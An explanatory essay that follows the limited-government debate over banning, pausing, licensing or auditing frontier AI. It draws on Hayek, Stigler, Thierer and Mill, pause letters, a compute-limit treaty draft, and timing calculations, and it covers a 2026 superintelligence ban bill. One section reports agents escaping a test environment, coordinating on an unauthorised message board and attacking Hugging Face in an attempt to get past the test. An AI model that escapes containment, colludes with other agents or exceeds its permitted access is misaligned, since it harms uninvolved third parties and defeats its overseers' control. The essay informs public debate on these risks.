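# Pausing, licensing or independently overseeing AI development: the limited-government debate

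## The options for governing AI and the limited-government ideas behind the dispute

Governments, AI companies and campaigners disagree about how much control the public should have over the development of advanced artificial intelligence. The dispute mostly concerns frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the superintelligence that may follow them, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in most or all intellectual tasks. Some people want to outlaw such systems. Others would hold developers only to the ordinary law of contract, fraud and negligence, and there are many positions in between.

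How to govern AI is an awkward question for people who favour limited government, the view that state power should be narrow, subject to general rules and hard to abuse. Libertarians, who hold a strong form of that view, usually oppose regulating new industries. That position is harder to defend for AI. A few companies control the leading models, so people who distrust concentrated power have reason to distrust those companies as well as the state. Some of the people who build the models also think the technology could escape human control.

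### Seven options, from a ban to self-regulation

The table lists the measures roughly from most to least restrictive. Penalties vary between laws, so the last column gives the usual kind.

| Option | Who decides | Before or after harm | What a disobedient firm faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ban:** nobody may build or release a given class of AI | A legislature, once, for everyone | Before | Civil or criminal penalties; orders to shut the system down |
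| **Pause:** development beyond some level stops for a time | A legislature, governments by treaty, or companies by agreement | Before | Penalties if the pause is law; if it is voluntary, little beyond bad publicity |
| **Licensing:** a developer needs official permission before training or releasing a model | An agency, case by case | Before | Refusal or loss of the licence; penalties for going ahead without one |
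| **Mandatory audit:** an outside body must examine models or safety practices | The legislature sets the duty; the auditor judges | Mostly before, then at intervals | Penalties for refusing; a bad report stops a release only where the law gives it that effect |
| **Transparency rule:** a developer must publish or report safety plans, tests and incidents | The developer picks its safety measures; the law fixes what it discloses | Before for plans and tests, after for incidents | Fines for silence or false statements |
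| **Liability:** a developer pays for harm it has caused | Courts | After, though the prospect of paying works earlier | Damages, sometimes a court order to change its conduct |
| **Self-regulation:** companies set their own rules | The company or an industry body | Either | Lost customers, staff or reputation; legal trouble only if it broke a contract or misled people |

The ranking is rough. A one-month pause is milder than a licence that the agency never grants, and unlimited liability could deter a company from a project that an auditor would have approved. Pacing, which means slowing improvements in AI capabilities without halting development, has no row of its own because a law, a licence condition or an agreement among companies could each bring it about. Liability is also a limited remedy for catastrophe, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and a court judgment cannot undo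 the harm.

Adam Thierer, a technology-policy analyst whose work recurs throughout this debate, proposed a shorter scale before frontier models existed. His *Technopanics and A Tech Precautionary Principle* (2012) sorts responses to technological risk into prohibition, "anticipatory regulation" (which includes licensing), "resiliency" (which includes education, transparency and labelling) and adaptation through trial and error. Thierer thought most real disputes were between anticipatory regulation and resiliency. On the longer list above, the main dispute would then be between licensing and transparency rules, with mandatory audits somewhere between the two.

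### What a regulator can know, and how it should rule

Much of the limited-government case against official control starts from the limits of what officials can know. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning because the facts an economy depends on are scattered among individuals, in incomplete and often contradictory pieces. One person knows that a machine is idle, another that a worker has an unused skill, and another that a ship is about to sail half empty. Statistics cannot give a central board this knowledge, because compiling them lumps together items whose differences may matter to the decision. Prices are a better way to convey what people need to know. If a source of tin fails, the price of tin rises, its users economise, and other people supply substitutes, though hardly any of them need to know what happened to the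 tin. Hayek concluded that decisions must rest with the "man on the spot".

Limited-government writers conclude that no agency can foresee what hospitals, programmers and small businesses will do with an AI model, so one that decides which models may exist will block uses it never thought of. This is a strong objection to officials steering the uses of AI, but a weaker one to a rule about dangerous capabilities. Hayek himself granted that a body of well-chosen experts may command the best available scientific knowledge, though he added that this only shifts the difficulty to choosing the experts. Whether a model could help someone build a weapon looks more like a scientific question than like the price of tin. Prices also tend to leave out harm to bystanders. And a few companies hold much of what people know about the inner workings of frontier models. Hayek described handing the planning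 to an organised industry as monopoly, a halfway arrangement that few people like when they see it.

Hayek also addressed the form that rules take. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he defined the rule of law to mean that government is bound by "rules fixed and announced beforehand", so that people can foresee with fair certainty how it will use its coercive powers and plan around them. He admitted that no state manages this perfectly, since legislators and officials are fallible.

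A strict policy can meet this demand better than a lenient one. A statute that forbids training any model above a stated amount of computation is severe, but a company can read it and know what is allowed. A licence that an agency grants once it is satisfied about safety might stop far fewer models, yet it leaves every applicant dependent on an official's judgement or goodwill. A person who fears arbitrary power above all could reasonably prefer the statute. However, it is hard to write a fixed rule that still fits next year's models. The legal scholars Marchant and Stevens observe in *Resilience* that both risk analysis and precaution have struggled with emerging technologies, including AI, largely because realistic risks are so hard to predict. Clear rules go out of date, and the obvious remedy is to give officials the discretion that Hayek warned about.

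### Regulatory capture

Even a well-informed regulator might serve the industry it regulates rather than the public. The Chicago economist George Stigler, in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), proposed that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", which then has it designed and run mainly for its own benefit. He argued that only the state has the power to coerce, and that an industry could ask for four uses of that power: subsidies, control over the entry of rivals, measures that hurt substitute products or help complementary ones, and price-fixing. Subsidies are the most obvious request, but they attract newcomers who share the money, while a barrier to entry keeps the gains with existing firms. Stigler therefore expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over entry. Holding a referendum on each favour would be too expensive, so voters give their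 representatives wide discretion, and an industry may obtain from those representatives what an informed public would refuse.

Stigler gave examples of regulation limiting competition. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had used its power to insure new banks to cut the rate of entry into banking by 60 percent. The number of licensed interstate truckers fell even as the freight they carried grew immensely and more than 5,000 applications for new certificates came in each year. Stigler also compared the weight limits that American states set on trucks in the early 1930s. States with more trucks on farms allowed heavier vehicles, as did states where longer railway hauls made trucks less of a threat to the railways. Texas and Louisiana made the aim of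 protecting railways plain by halving the permitted load for any truck that served two or more railway stations.

Later writers call this regulatory capture, meaning that a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates, often by keeping out their competitors. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase never appears in Stigler's article. In the AI debate, the idea creates a persistent suspicion that a large developer asking for licensing wants to keep competitors out of its market.

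A retrospective in ProMarket, an economics publication, lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article and gives the famous "as a rule" sentence as the main example. Some of Stigler's own numbers also complicate the popular version of his argument, because they show that capture need not favour the largest firms. When the federal government handed out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas worth 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent, because small firms counted for more in politics than they did in the market.

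Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's milder reading, that rules which do some good for health or safety can still reduce competition. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective costs a great deal, and large established companies can bear the expense more easily than small innovators. The American bank reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but they also led many small banks to leave the business. Drug approval is only one example of licensing, but Peltzman's version is the more useful one to apply to AI. If a rule benefits Anthropic or OpenAI, two of the leading developers, that is a reason to look hard at how Congress or a state drafted it, but the rule may still reduce a danger.

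### Permissionless innovation and the precautionary principle

In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2014) turns these doubts about regulators into a general presumption. He asks whether the creators of a new technology must seek officials' blessing before they develop and deploy it, which he calls "the permission question", and answers no by default. He would let experiments go ahead unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm. Society would deal with problems as they appear, through social norms, voluntary self-regulation and the enforcement of existing law, especially the common law that judges develop case by case. He contrasts this with the precautionary principle, which he defines as the belief that society should curtail or disallow innovations until their developers prove them harmless.

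The two positions differ most sharply over the burden of proof. Thierer argues that an innovator cannot prove that a technology will never cause harm, while a critic can always describe some theoretical harm, so a rule that puts the burden on the innovator permits nothing. Drawing on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, he adds that "trial without error" also forgoes the knowledge that errors bring, including how to reduce existing hazards. Society also loses whatever a restriction keeps from being built. Commercial use of the internet was illegal until 1989, and nobody at the time could have listed what that rule was preventing. Thierer also cites scares that faded, such as those over caller ID in the 1990s and Gmail in 2004.

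Defenders of precaution reply that Thierer has picked its most extreme form. The Encyclopaedia Britannica's definition, quoted in the Institute for Policy Innovation's critique *Permissionless Innovation vs. the Precautionary Principle*, says that the principle "legitimizes the adoption of preventative measures" against potential risks, and it does not require proof of harmlessness. Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir, in a white paper introduced by the Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, go further and accuse some policymakers of presenting precaution as little better than machine-breaking in order to advance a libertarian agenda. In *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything?* (2017), on the Technology Liberation Front blog, Thierer conceded that the precautionary principle has many versions and that neither camp has a widely shared account of what counts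 as technological harm.

He has also always made exceptions. In the 2012 paper, he accepts that most citizens may not own bazookas or uranium, because unrestricted use could cause intolerable harm, and in the 2014 book he accepts precaution in "extremely rare" cases of catastrophic harm. He also cites the journalist Tim Harford's point that adapting by trial and error requires confidence that we can withstand the consequences of failure. Whether that condition holds is the main question when the argument is applied to AI. Society could obviously survive being wrong about Gmail, but people who want to restrict frontier AI think it belongs in the same category as uranium. Thierer's framework does not rule out such restrictions in principle, but it requires their supporters to provide evidence.

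### Mill and the risk to other people

The exception for catastrophic harm has an older basis in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which holds that society may compel a person only "to prevent harm to others"; his own good, physical or moral, is not a sufficient reason. Libertarians use this harm principle effectively against paternalism, but a company that builds a dangerous machine can't rely on it, because the danger falls on other people.

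Mill also allowed the state to act before anyone was injured. Where there is "a definite risk of damage" to an individual or the public, he wrote, the matter is no longer one of liberty but of morality or law. He left people free to run risks together when everyone affected had given "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent". Most people have not given AI developers this consent. So a principle usually used to limit the state can also justify restraining a company that imposes a grave risk on others.

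In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill warned that probable harm can justify interference but does not always do so. He also thought governments were more likely to abuse the power to prevent crime than the power to punish it, because an official can argue that almost any legitimate freedom makes some crime easier.

Mill's example is the sale of poison. He thought the state should prohibit it if murder were its only use. Because poison also has honest uses, he would require a warning label, and perhaps a register in which the seller records the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. He would not require a doctor's certificate in every case, because that would make poison always expensive and sometimes impossible to get. This position is close to accepting a transparency rule and rejecting a universal licence. But Mill did accept licences for public houses. He would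 let the authorities restrict the trade to people of good conduct and withdraw permission after repeated disorder, but not cap the number of houses. The distinction applies well to AI, where a licence can be either a check on behaviour that anyone may pass or a limit on how many may enter. Stigler thought industries wanted the limit on entry.

Poison is an imperfect guide to AI, because a register helps to catch a murderer but does much less against a harm too large for later punishment to matter. The argument then depends on whether the risk from AI is "definite" in Mill's sense. The software engineer Ian Duncan argues in *Who Owns the Machines?* (2026) that it is not. He notes that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the odds of human extinction within a decade above one in ten. Duncan objects that such figures have no base rate or reference class behind them and calls them "vibes with a percent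 sign". He is right that nobody has measured these probabilities, but that doesn't show they are low, and Mill gives no rule for a risk whose size is in dispute.

### Which power to fear

People who share most of these premises reach very different conclusions because they rank the dangers differently. Jennifer Huddleston (2026), in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that there are better remedies than "shutting down innovation"; her side of the debate is most wary of the state. Duncan worries most about cheap AI-assisted hacking and about a handful of companies exploiting public fear to lock everyone else out of the technology. He also doubts that oversight would be independent, since the overseers come from the same small Bay Area circle as the people they oversee. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, fears AI systems that nobody controls.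 His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) calls for outside evaluators working inside every frontier company and a coordinated slowdown, with governments involved. Others expect humans to lose control of the economy and institutions gradually, rather than through a dramatic escape. Each remedy tends to increase a danger that someone else fears. A licensing agency might restrain a reckless developer, but it would also enlarge the state and shelter the biggest firms. Without such an agency, a free market leaves those firms to judge their own safety.

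### Why the question became urgent in 2026

Amodei gives two reasons for his change of mind, and the same two changed the wider debate. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then speeds up the next round. He writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly for this reason, both at Anthropic and across the industry. Amodei has a financial stake in the product he is describing, but he also has inside knowledge of its development. If he is right, the case for learning by trial and error is weaker, because there is less time to learn from an error before a more powerful system arrives.

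The other reason is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of some of its most advanced models. Reuters' *OpenAI models 'go rogue'* (2026), relying on the company's first account, reported that an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) escaped its controlled environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Many more agents turned out to be involved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents an inquiry by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages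 and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack over six days. The agents were trying to get past the test. OpenAI accepted the figure of 700 and called the episode a "warning shot". California later sued the company over it.

Nobody was hurt, and Amodei himself describes the economic damage as minimal. He is alarmed because he worries that in six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet, a forecast people may reasonably doubt. But the incident showed that AI agents can harm a third party without instructions from any human, which a critic could have dismissed as hypothetical before July. Hugging Face was an identifiable victim that had not consented, which is the situation Mill had in mind. The Washington Examiner reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within weeks.

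OpenAI, though, largely determined what outsiders could learn about the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes complaints that the company gave the investigators only six days on site and limited their investigation to the attack on Hugging Face, excluding the agents' earlier efforts to break out of the test environment and move through OpenAI's own network.

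## Calls to pause AI development, 2023 to 2026

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause and governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules, which independent experts would then audit. Existing models could stay in use, and other AI research could continue. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research.

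No leading laboratory paused, and Musk announced his own AI company within four months. In May 2023 the heads of the main companies signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it committed them to nothing. On LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, rahulxyz (2026) complains in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* that the companies have since "stepped on the gas".

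In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely, along with strong public support. This was a much larger request than the 2023 letter, which set a minimum length for the pause but no conditions for ending it. The 2025 prohibition would last until its conditions were met, however long that took. A bill in Congress would now turn a version of the statement into law.

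Polls suggest that most Americans share some of the concerns behind calls for a pause. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64 percent of US adults said that AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8 percent said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll a month earlier, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These answers do not establish support for a pause, because someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want a treaty, a licensing agency or just fewer chatbots in schools.

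### The argument in 2026

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes a careful case for slowing down in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He starts from the fact that safety research takes time. If developers reach each new level of capability before they know how to control it, he argues, they will eventually build something that kills or disempowers everyone. Many opponents of slowing down accept that this could happen. Carlsmith thinks they should then admit that "our plan is to die" in the cases where only a slowdown would save humanity.

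His conclusion is milder than that line suggests. He mainly wants governments and companies to have the option of stopping, which he calls "building the brakes". He doubts that one long halt is the best design and would prefer a series of checkpoints, with restrictions at each new level of capability until developers meet the safety standard for that level. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Anthropic itself called in June 2026 for the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development.

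Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding excessive regulation, and calls the stakes of regulating too much "minuscule" beside those of regulating too little. She also isn't much troubled by badly designed rules, because she expects that they would usually slow development unintentionally.

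That last step is the weak one, because a bad rule can do more than slow AI down. It can push AI development into military programmes, overload safety staff with paperwork, or protect the largest firms from competitors in the way Stigler described. Someone who fears those outcomes can accept Grace's ranking of the stakes and still care a great deal about how rules are drafted.

Other advocates see no tolerable alternative to stopping. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews plans for keeping humans in charge of superintelligent systems and concludes that all of them are at least as doomed as handing over control, except not building such systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the most uncompromising case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states its thesis. Neither support for a ban nor opposition to it follows the usual party lines.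 In an anniversary review with the same title as the book, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) note that the book won praise from both Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon.

### What enforcement would involve

The 2023 letter gave almost no detail on enforcement. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit Yudkowsky co-founded, have since drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries would be the first members of an executive council with power over the agreement, and the coalition would recruit or pressure all other countries.

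Its basic limit is on the total arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The treaty would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need the coalition's approval and would work under its monitoring, which amounts to licensing. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit is low by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models but could not train new ones on that scale.

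To enforce this, governments would have to know where the chips are. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised processors, and only a few companies can make the best ones, so the coalition could track new chips from the factory. Police and intelligence agencies would have to find existing chips, using sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, informants and surprise inspections. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to these facilities, and chips with built-in, tamper-resistant monitoring might later reduce the need for visits.

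If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a cluster at the 16-chip limit would take about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and about four years to reach 10²⁴. A small hidden cluster could therefore evade the approval rule fairly easily but would struggle to break the outright ban.

That holds only if training methods do not improve. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same safety margin at that rate, the coalition would have to cut the 16-chip limit to about five chips after one year and fewer than two after two years, and would eventually have to police home computers. They also point out that the transformer design behind today's language models alone saved roughly two years' worth of computation.

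This is why they would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or that would defeat the monitoring, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research. Governments would check on those people through interviews, whistleblower schemes and intelligence gathering. If a state broke the rules or refused to join, the coalition would start with export controls, diplomacy and sanctions, and could escalate to unspecified means of disrupting a project.

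### Surveillance and lasting state power

A defender of limited government could accept the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which is the kind of fixed rule Hayek wanted, though the council could change the thresholds after the treaty took effect. The research ban is harder to accept because somebody has to decide which ideas lead towards superintelligence, and the answer will change as the science does. Researchers could not be sure in advance which projects were legal, and intelligence services would watch them because of what they know how to do.

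Scher and colleagues concede that officials could abuse the centralised computing, the monitoring and the tracking of researchers. They mainly reply that the present course is worse. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners, they argue, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. A treaty would at least give everyone else time to prepare. They also note that the US government already restricts the publication of nuclear research, inspects nuclear facilities and conducts extensive surveillance, including of Americans. They suggest multilateral control, narrowly defined powers and transparency as safeguards.

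People who distrust concentrated power in general should take the first reply seriously. The appeal to precedent will persuade few libertarians, who tend to see existing surveillance as a reason for alarm. The safeguards are also weak. American and Chinese inspectors would have strong reasons to catch each other's governments cheating on chips, but little reason to protect the other country's citizens from its police.

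Carlsmith offers more specific protections, including sunset clauses (dates on which powers lapse unless someone renews them) and oversight divided among several independent bodies. He worries less about domestic regulators, because an agency can have the power to stop development without controlling the technology itself. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies aircraft but doesn't build them. There is no neutral referee between countries, so whoever has the power to approve AI tends to have the power to build it too. He also thinks the surveillance needed to be confident that nobody anywhere was secretly improving algorithms would be "extremely scary" in itself, even with technology to protect privacy.

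He would therefore rely mainly on controlling chips and accept that such a regime might hold for only a few years. The limited-government objection depends heavily on how long the pause is meant to last. A halt of two or three years could be enforced largely through data centres, which are big, expensive and hard to hide. MIRI's researchers have in mind a halt that might last decades, which would also require monitoring scientists.

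The MIRI draft concentrates on training because it was meant to take effect before anyone had trained a dangerous model. It warns that once AI can do much of the work of AI research, governments would also have to control how people run existing models, which would be more invasive. By Amodei's account, that stage has begun. If he is right, an effective pause in 2027 would need more intrusive powers than those in the 2025 draft.

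Some opponents reject a pause solely because it would give governments and committees more power. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* reports this objection from two commentators known as janus and antra, and answers that committees with a serious task can do good work. That is true, but the usual fear is that a competent committee will keep its powers after the task is done.

### Would China and other rivals carry on?

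The most common practical objection to a pause is that a country that stops will lose to one that doesn't. Advocates of a treaty largely agree that this would happen if one country stopped alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere would gain perhaps two years. Advocates and critics disagree about whether the American and Chinese governments could ever make an agreement that both would keep.

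People often describe the competition between countries to build superintelligence as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks this is too pessimistic. In his hypothetical example, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds it first and 60 percent if the rival does, and whoever builds it first leads the world if humanity survives. If both hold back, the chance of extinction falls to 10 percent, and the eventual world order is somewhere between one led by your country and one led by the rival.

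If its rival is racing, a country does better to race too. When the rival is holding back, the better choice depends on how much the country dislikes the prospect of the rival leading. If extinction scores 0, a world the country leads scores 1 and a world the rival leads scores *v*, then racing is worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.9 times the midpoint of 1 and *v*, or 0.45 + 0.45*v*. Holding back is better whenever *v* is above about 0.11. So an American government should match Chinese restraint unless it thinks a Chinese-led future would be worth less than a ninth of an American-led one. Game theorists call this kind of situation a stag hunt, in which cooperation and racing are each stable once both sides expect them.

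The probabilities are invented, and the conclusion holds only if both governments believe something like them. Carlsmith admits that a leader who thinks the danger is imaginary will race regardless. Someone who considers permanent dictatorship as bad as extinction would set *v* at zero and also race. Carlsmith criticises people in AI safety for dismissing that worry. The example still shows that the existence of a rival doesn't settle whether to race.

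Trust is the harder problem, because satellites can find data centres but not a small team of mathematicians with a better algorithm. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a cheat with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He also notes that the Soviet Union ran a huge secret bioweapons programme while bound by a treaty that had no effective means of verification. If a pause allowed for later approvals, international assessors would have to examine American companies' methods, and the US government would assume that anything they saw would be passed to the Chinese government.

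Grace thinks people give up on coordination too readily. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (AI Impacts, 2022), she mocked those who believed they might build a machine that could remake the world but thought it delusional to try to coordinate a number of people. In *An easy coordination problem* (2026), she adds that four of the people apparently giving in to the arms race themselves say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk. This is a fair criticism of the companies, but it applies less to governments. Scher and colleagues judged in mid-2025 that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

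### Whether a pause would ever end

Temporary powers tend to outlast their purpose, and here the purpose is open-ended. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as a years-long record of making AI systems reliably follow human intentions, a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. World leaders might add others, such as a solution to mass unemployment. A government that wanted to keep its powers could always find one of these conditions unmet. Whoever wants to restart development bears the burden of proof, an arrangement Thierer objects to in the precautionary principle.

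Grace thinks a pause is unlikely to become permanent. If advanced AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people will not forget about it, and she compares opponents of a pause to a man on fire who won't let anyone put him out in case he can never get warm again. Carlsmith also doubts that a pause would be permanent, because he expects people to evade any restrictions too often for them to last forever. Both arguments still leave room for a ban of thirty or forty years, which would be close to permanent for most adults now alive. A sunset clause would address this more directly, because legislators would have to vote to continue the pause, but a rival would also know when the pause could end and could wait for that date.

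In another LessWrong post, *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) raises a related fear, that a pause would frighten investors. The post argues that AI progress depends on steady improvement in computer chips and an enormous surge of investment, and that a pause would end the surge, leaving only the slow improvement in chips. It concludes that this may be the best chance humanity ever gets to build superintelligence.

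The first half is plausible, because companies are spending in the expectation of much better models and a credible halt would destroy that expectation. But on wolajacy's own account chips would keep improving, so a later generation could do the same work for far less money. A pause would then delay progress, perhaps for a long time, but not end it. Other critics of a pause worry about the opposite, that unused chips and algorithms will accumulate and produce a dangerous leap when the restrictions end. A pause could have both effects to some degree, but a larger fall in investment would leave fewer chips and algorithms to accumulate.

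### What a delay costs in lives

If superintelligence would cure disease, delaying it would mean deaths it could have prevented. As an illustration only, suppose a safe superintelligence would immediately end all deaths and an unsafe one would kill everyone. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.73 percent. Among people now alive, a one-year delay would then save as many lives as it lost, on average, if the extra safety work cut the chance of everyone dying by about 0.7 percentage points.

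The exact figure is somewhat lower, because some of those who die during the delay would have died in a failed launch anyway. If *p* is the risk of launching today, the break-even reduction is roughly 0.7 × (1 − *p*) percentage points. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent (*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, 2026). At that risk, a year's delay would break even if the work done in it lowered the risk by less than 0.4 points. At a 1 percent risk, the year's work would have to remove about 70 percent of the danger. If the risk is below about 0.7 percent, even eliminating it would not justify the wait.

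Carlsmith makes nearly the same calculation, with an annual death rate of 0.75 percent. He thinks safety research could easily reduce the risk from AI by more than 0.75 percentage points a year for at least a few years, though maybe not for decades. He adds that people who care about future generations should compare this reduction with the yearly risk of extinction from other causes, such as engineered pandemics. He estimates that risk at about 0.1 percent, which makes waiting look much better.

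The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to make superintelligence a serious topic, is closer to the opponents of a pause. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares the world to a patient with heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence held everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching now would then give the average person more expected years of life than never launching if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent.

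Superintelligence can be delayed without being abandoned, so Bostrom also calculates how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. The table gives some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for people who value distant years as much as near ones. If research reduces the risk by 10 percent a year, a 50 percent risk falls to 45 percent in the first year.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
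|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

These figures support a pause of several years for anyone who shares Irving's estimate and thinks safety research is going reasonably well, even though the paper has a reputation as an argument for haste. When research is making almost no progress, they support waiting only if the danger is extreme.

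Much depends on the assumed death rate. Bostrom converts the 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, which Carlsmith thinks is too high by enough to matter. The world's population is fairly young, and only about 0.7 percent of it will die in the next year. Using this lower rate reverses one of the results in the table. If the starting risk is 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, the first year of waiting removes half a percentage point, which is too little to justify a delay at Bostrom's death rate but enough at 0.7 percent. Bostrom's figure is more reasonable over several decades, because the people now alive will be older.

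Other assumptions matter as much. If people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before, the best delay in that case rises from zero to 29 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice would drop from 97 to 33 percent. Bostrom also grants that a breakthrough against ageing from ordinary medicine or weaker AI could justify waiting up to 50 years. He deliberately leaves future generations out of the calculation.

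Because Bostrom's method adds up expected years, it also treats a 96 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to certainly killing 96 percent of humanity so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept the second bargain. The Swedish academic Olle Häggström finds the paper's case for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's reasoning would make people of Häggström's age, 58, more impatient than most, but he writes in *Full speed ahead* that he is afraid AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

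Bostrom does want a pause, but later. He expects safety research to go fastest once developers can test the finished system, so in many of his scenarios the best course is to build it quickly and then wait months or a few years before releasing it widely. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and that the halt must come before such a model exists. Bostrom's plan also requires developers to keep a superhuman system securely contained while they study it, and OpenAI could not contain even the weaker agents that attacked Hugging Face.

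## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the 119th Congress). Sanders is an independent from Vermont, and Casar, a Texas Democrat, chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, as campaigners had demanded, pause the most advanced AI development and then license whatever resumed. An Associated Press report in Fortune, *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and it has not become law. Its wording still matters because a criminal statute has to define things that an open letter can leave vague.

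### What the bill would ban

The bill would ban building or deploying any system that meets either of its two definitions of superintelligence. According to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), one covers a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and the other covers a system that could devise and execute a plan to destroy or disempower humanity.

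The sponsors started with a broader definition. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from early September, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Several models already on sale arguably match people at a broad range of tasks. Beating people at most tasks is a higher bar, but whether a system meets it would still depend on which people and tasks a court used for the comparison.

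In an interview clip, Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar describes superintelligence as AI so powerful that humans can no longer control it or turn it off, whereas the bill's first definition is based on ability. That definition would ban a system that outperformed people at most tasks, even if it shut down whenever its operator asked. It would not cover a self-copying program of modest intelligence that nobody could switch off. Casar's description is closer to what people fear, but a developer would struggle to apply it before a system had escaped.

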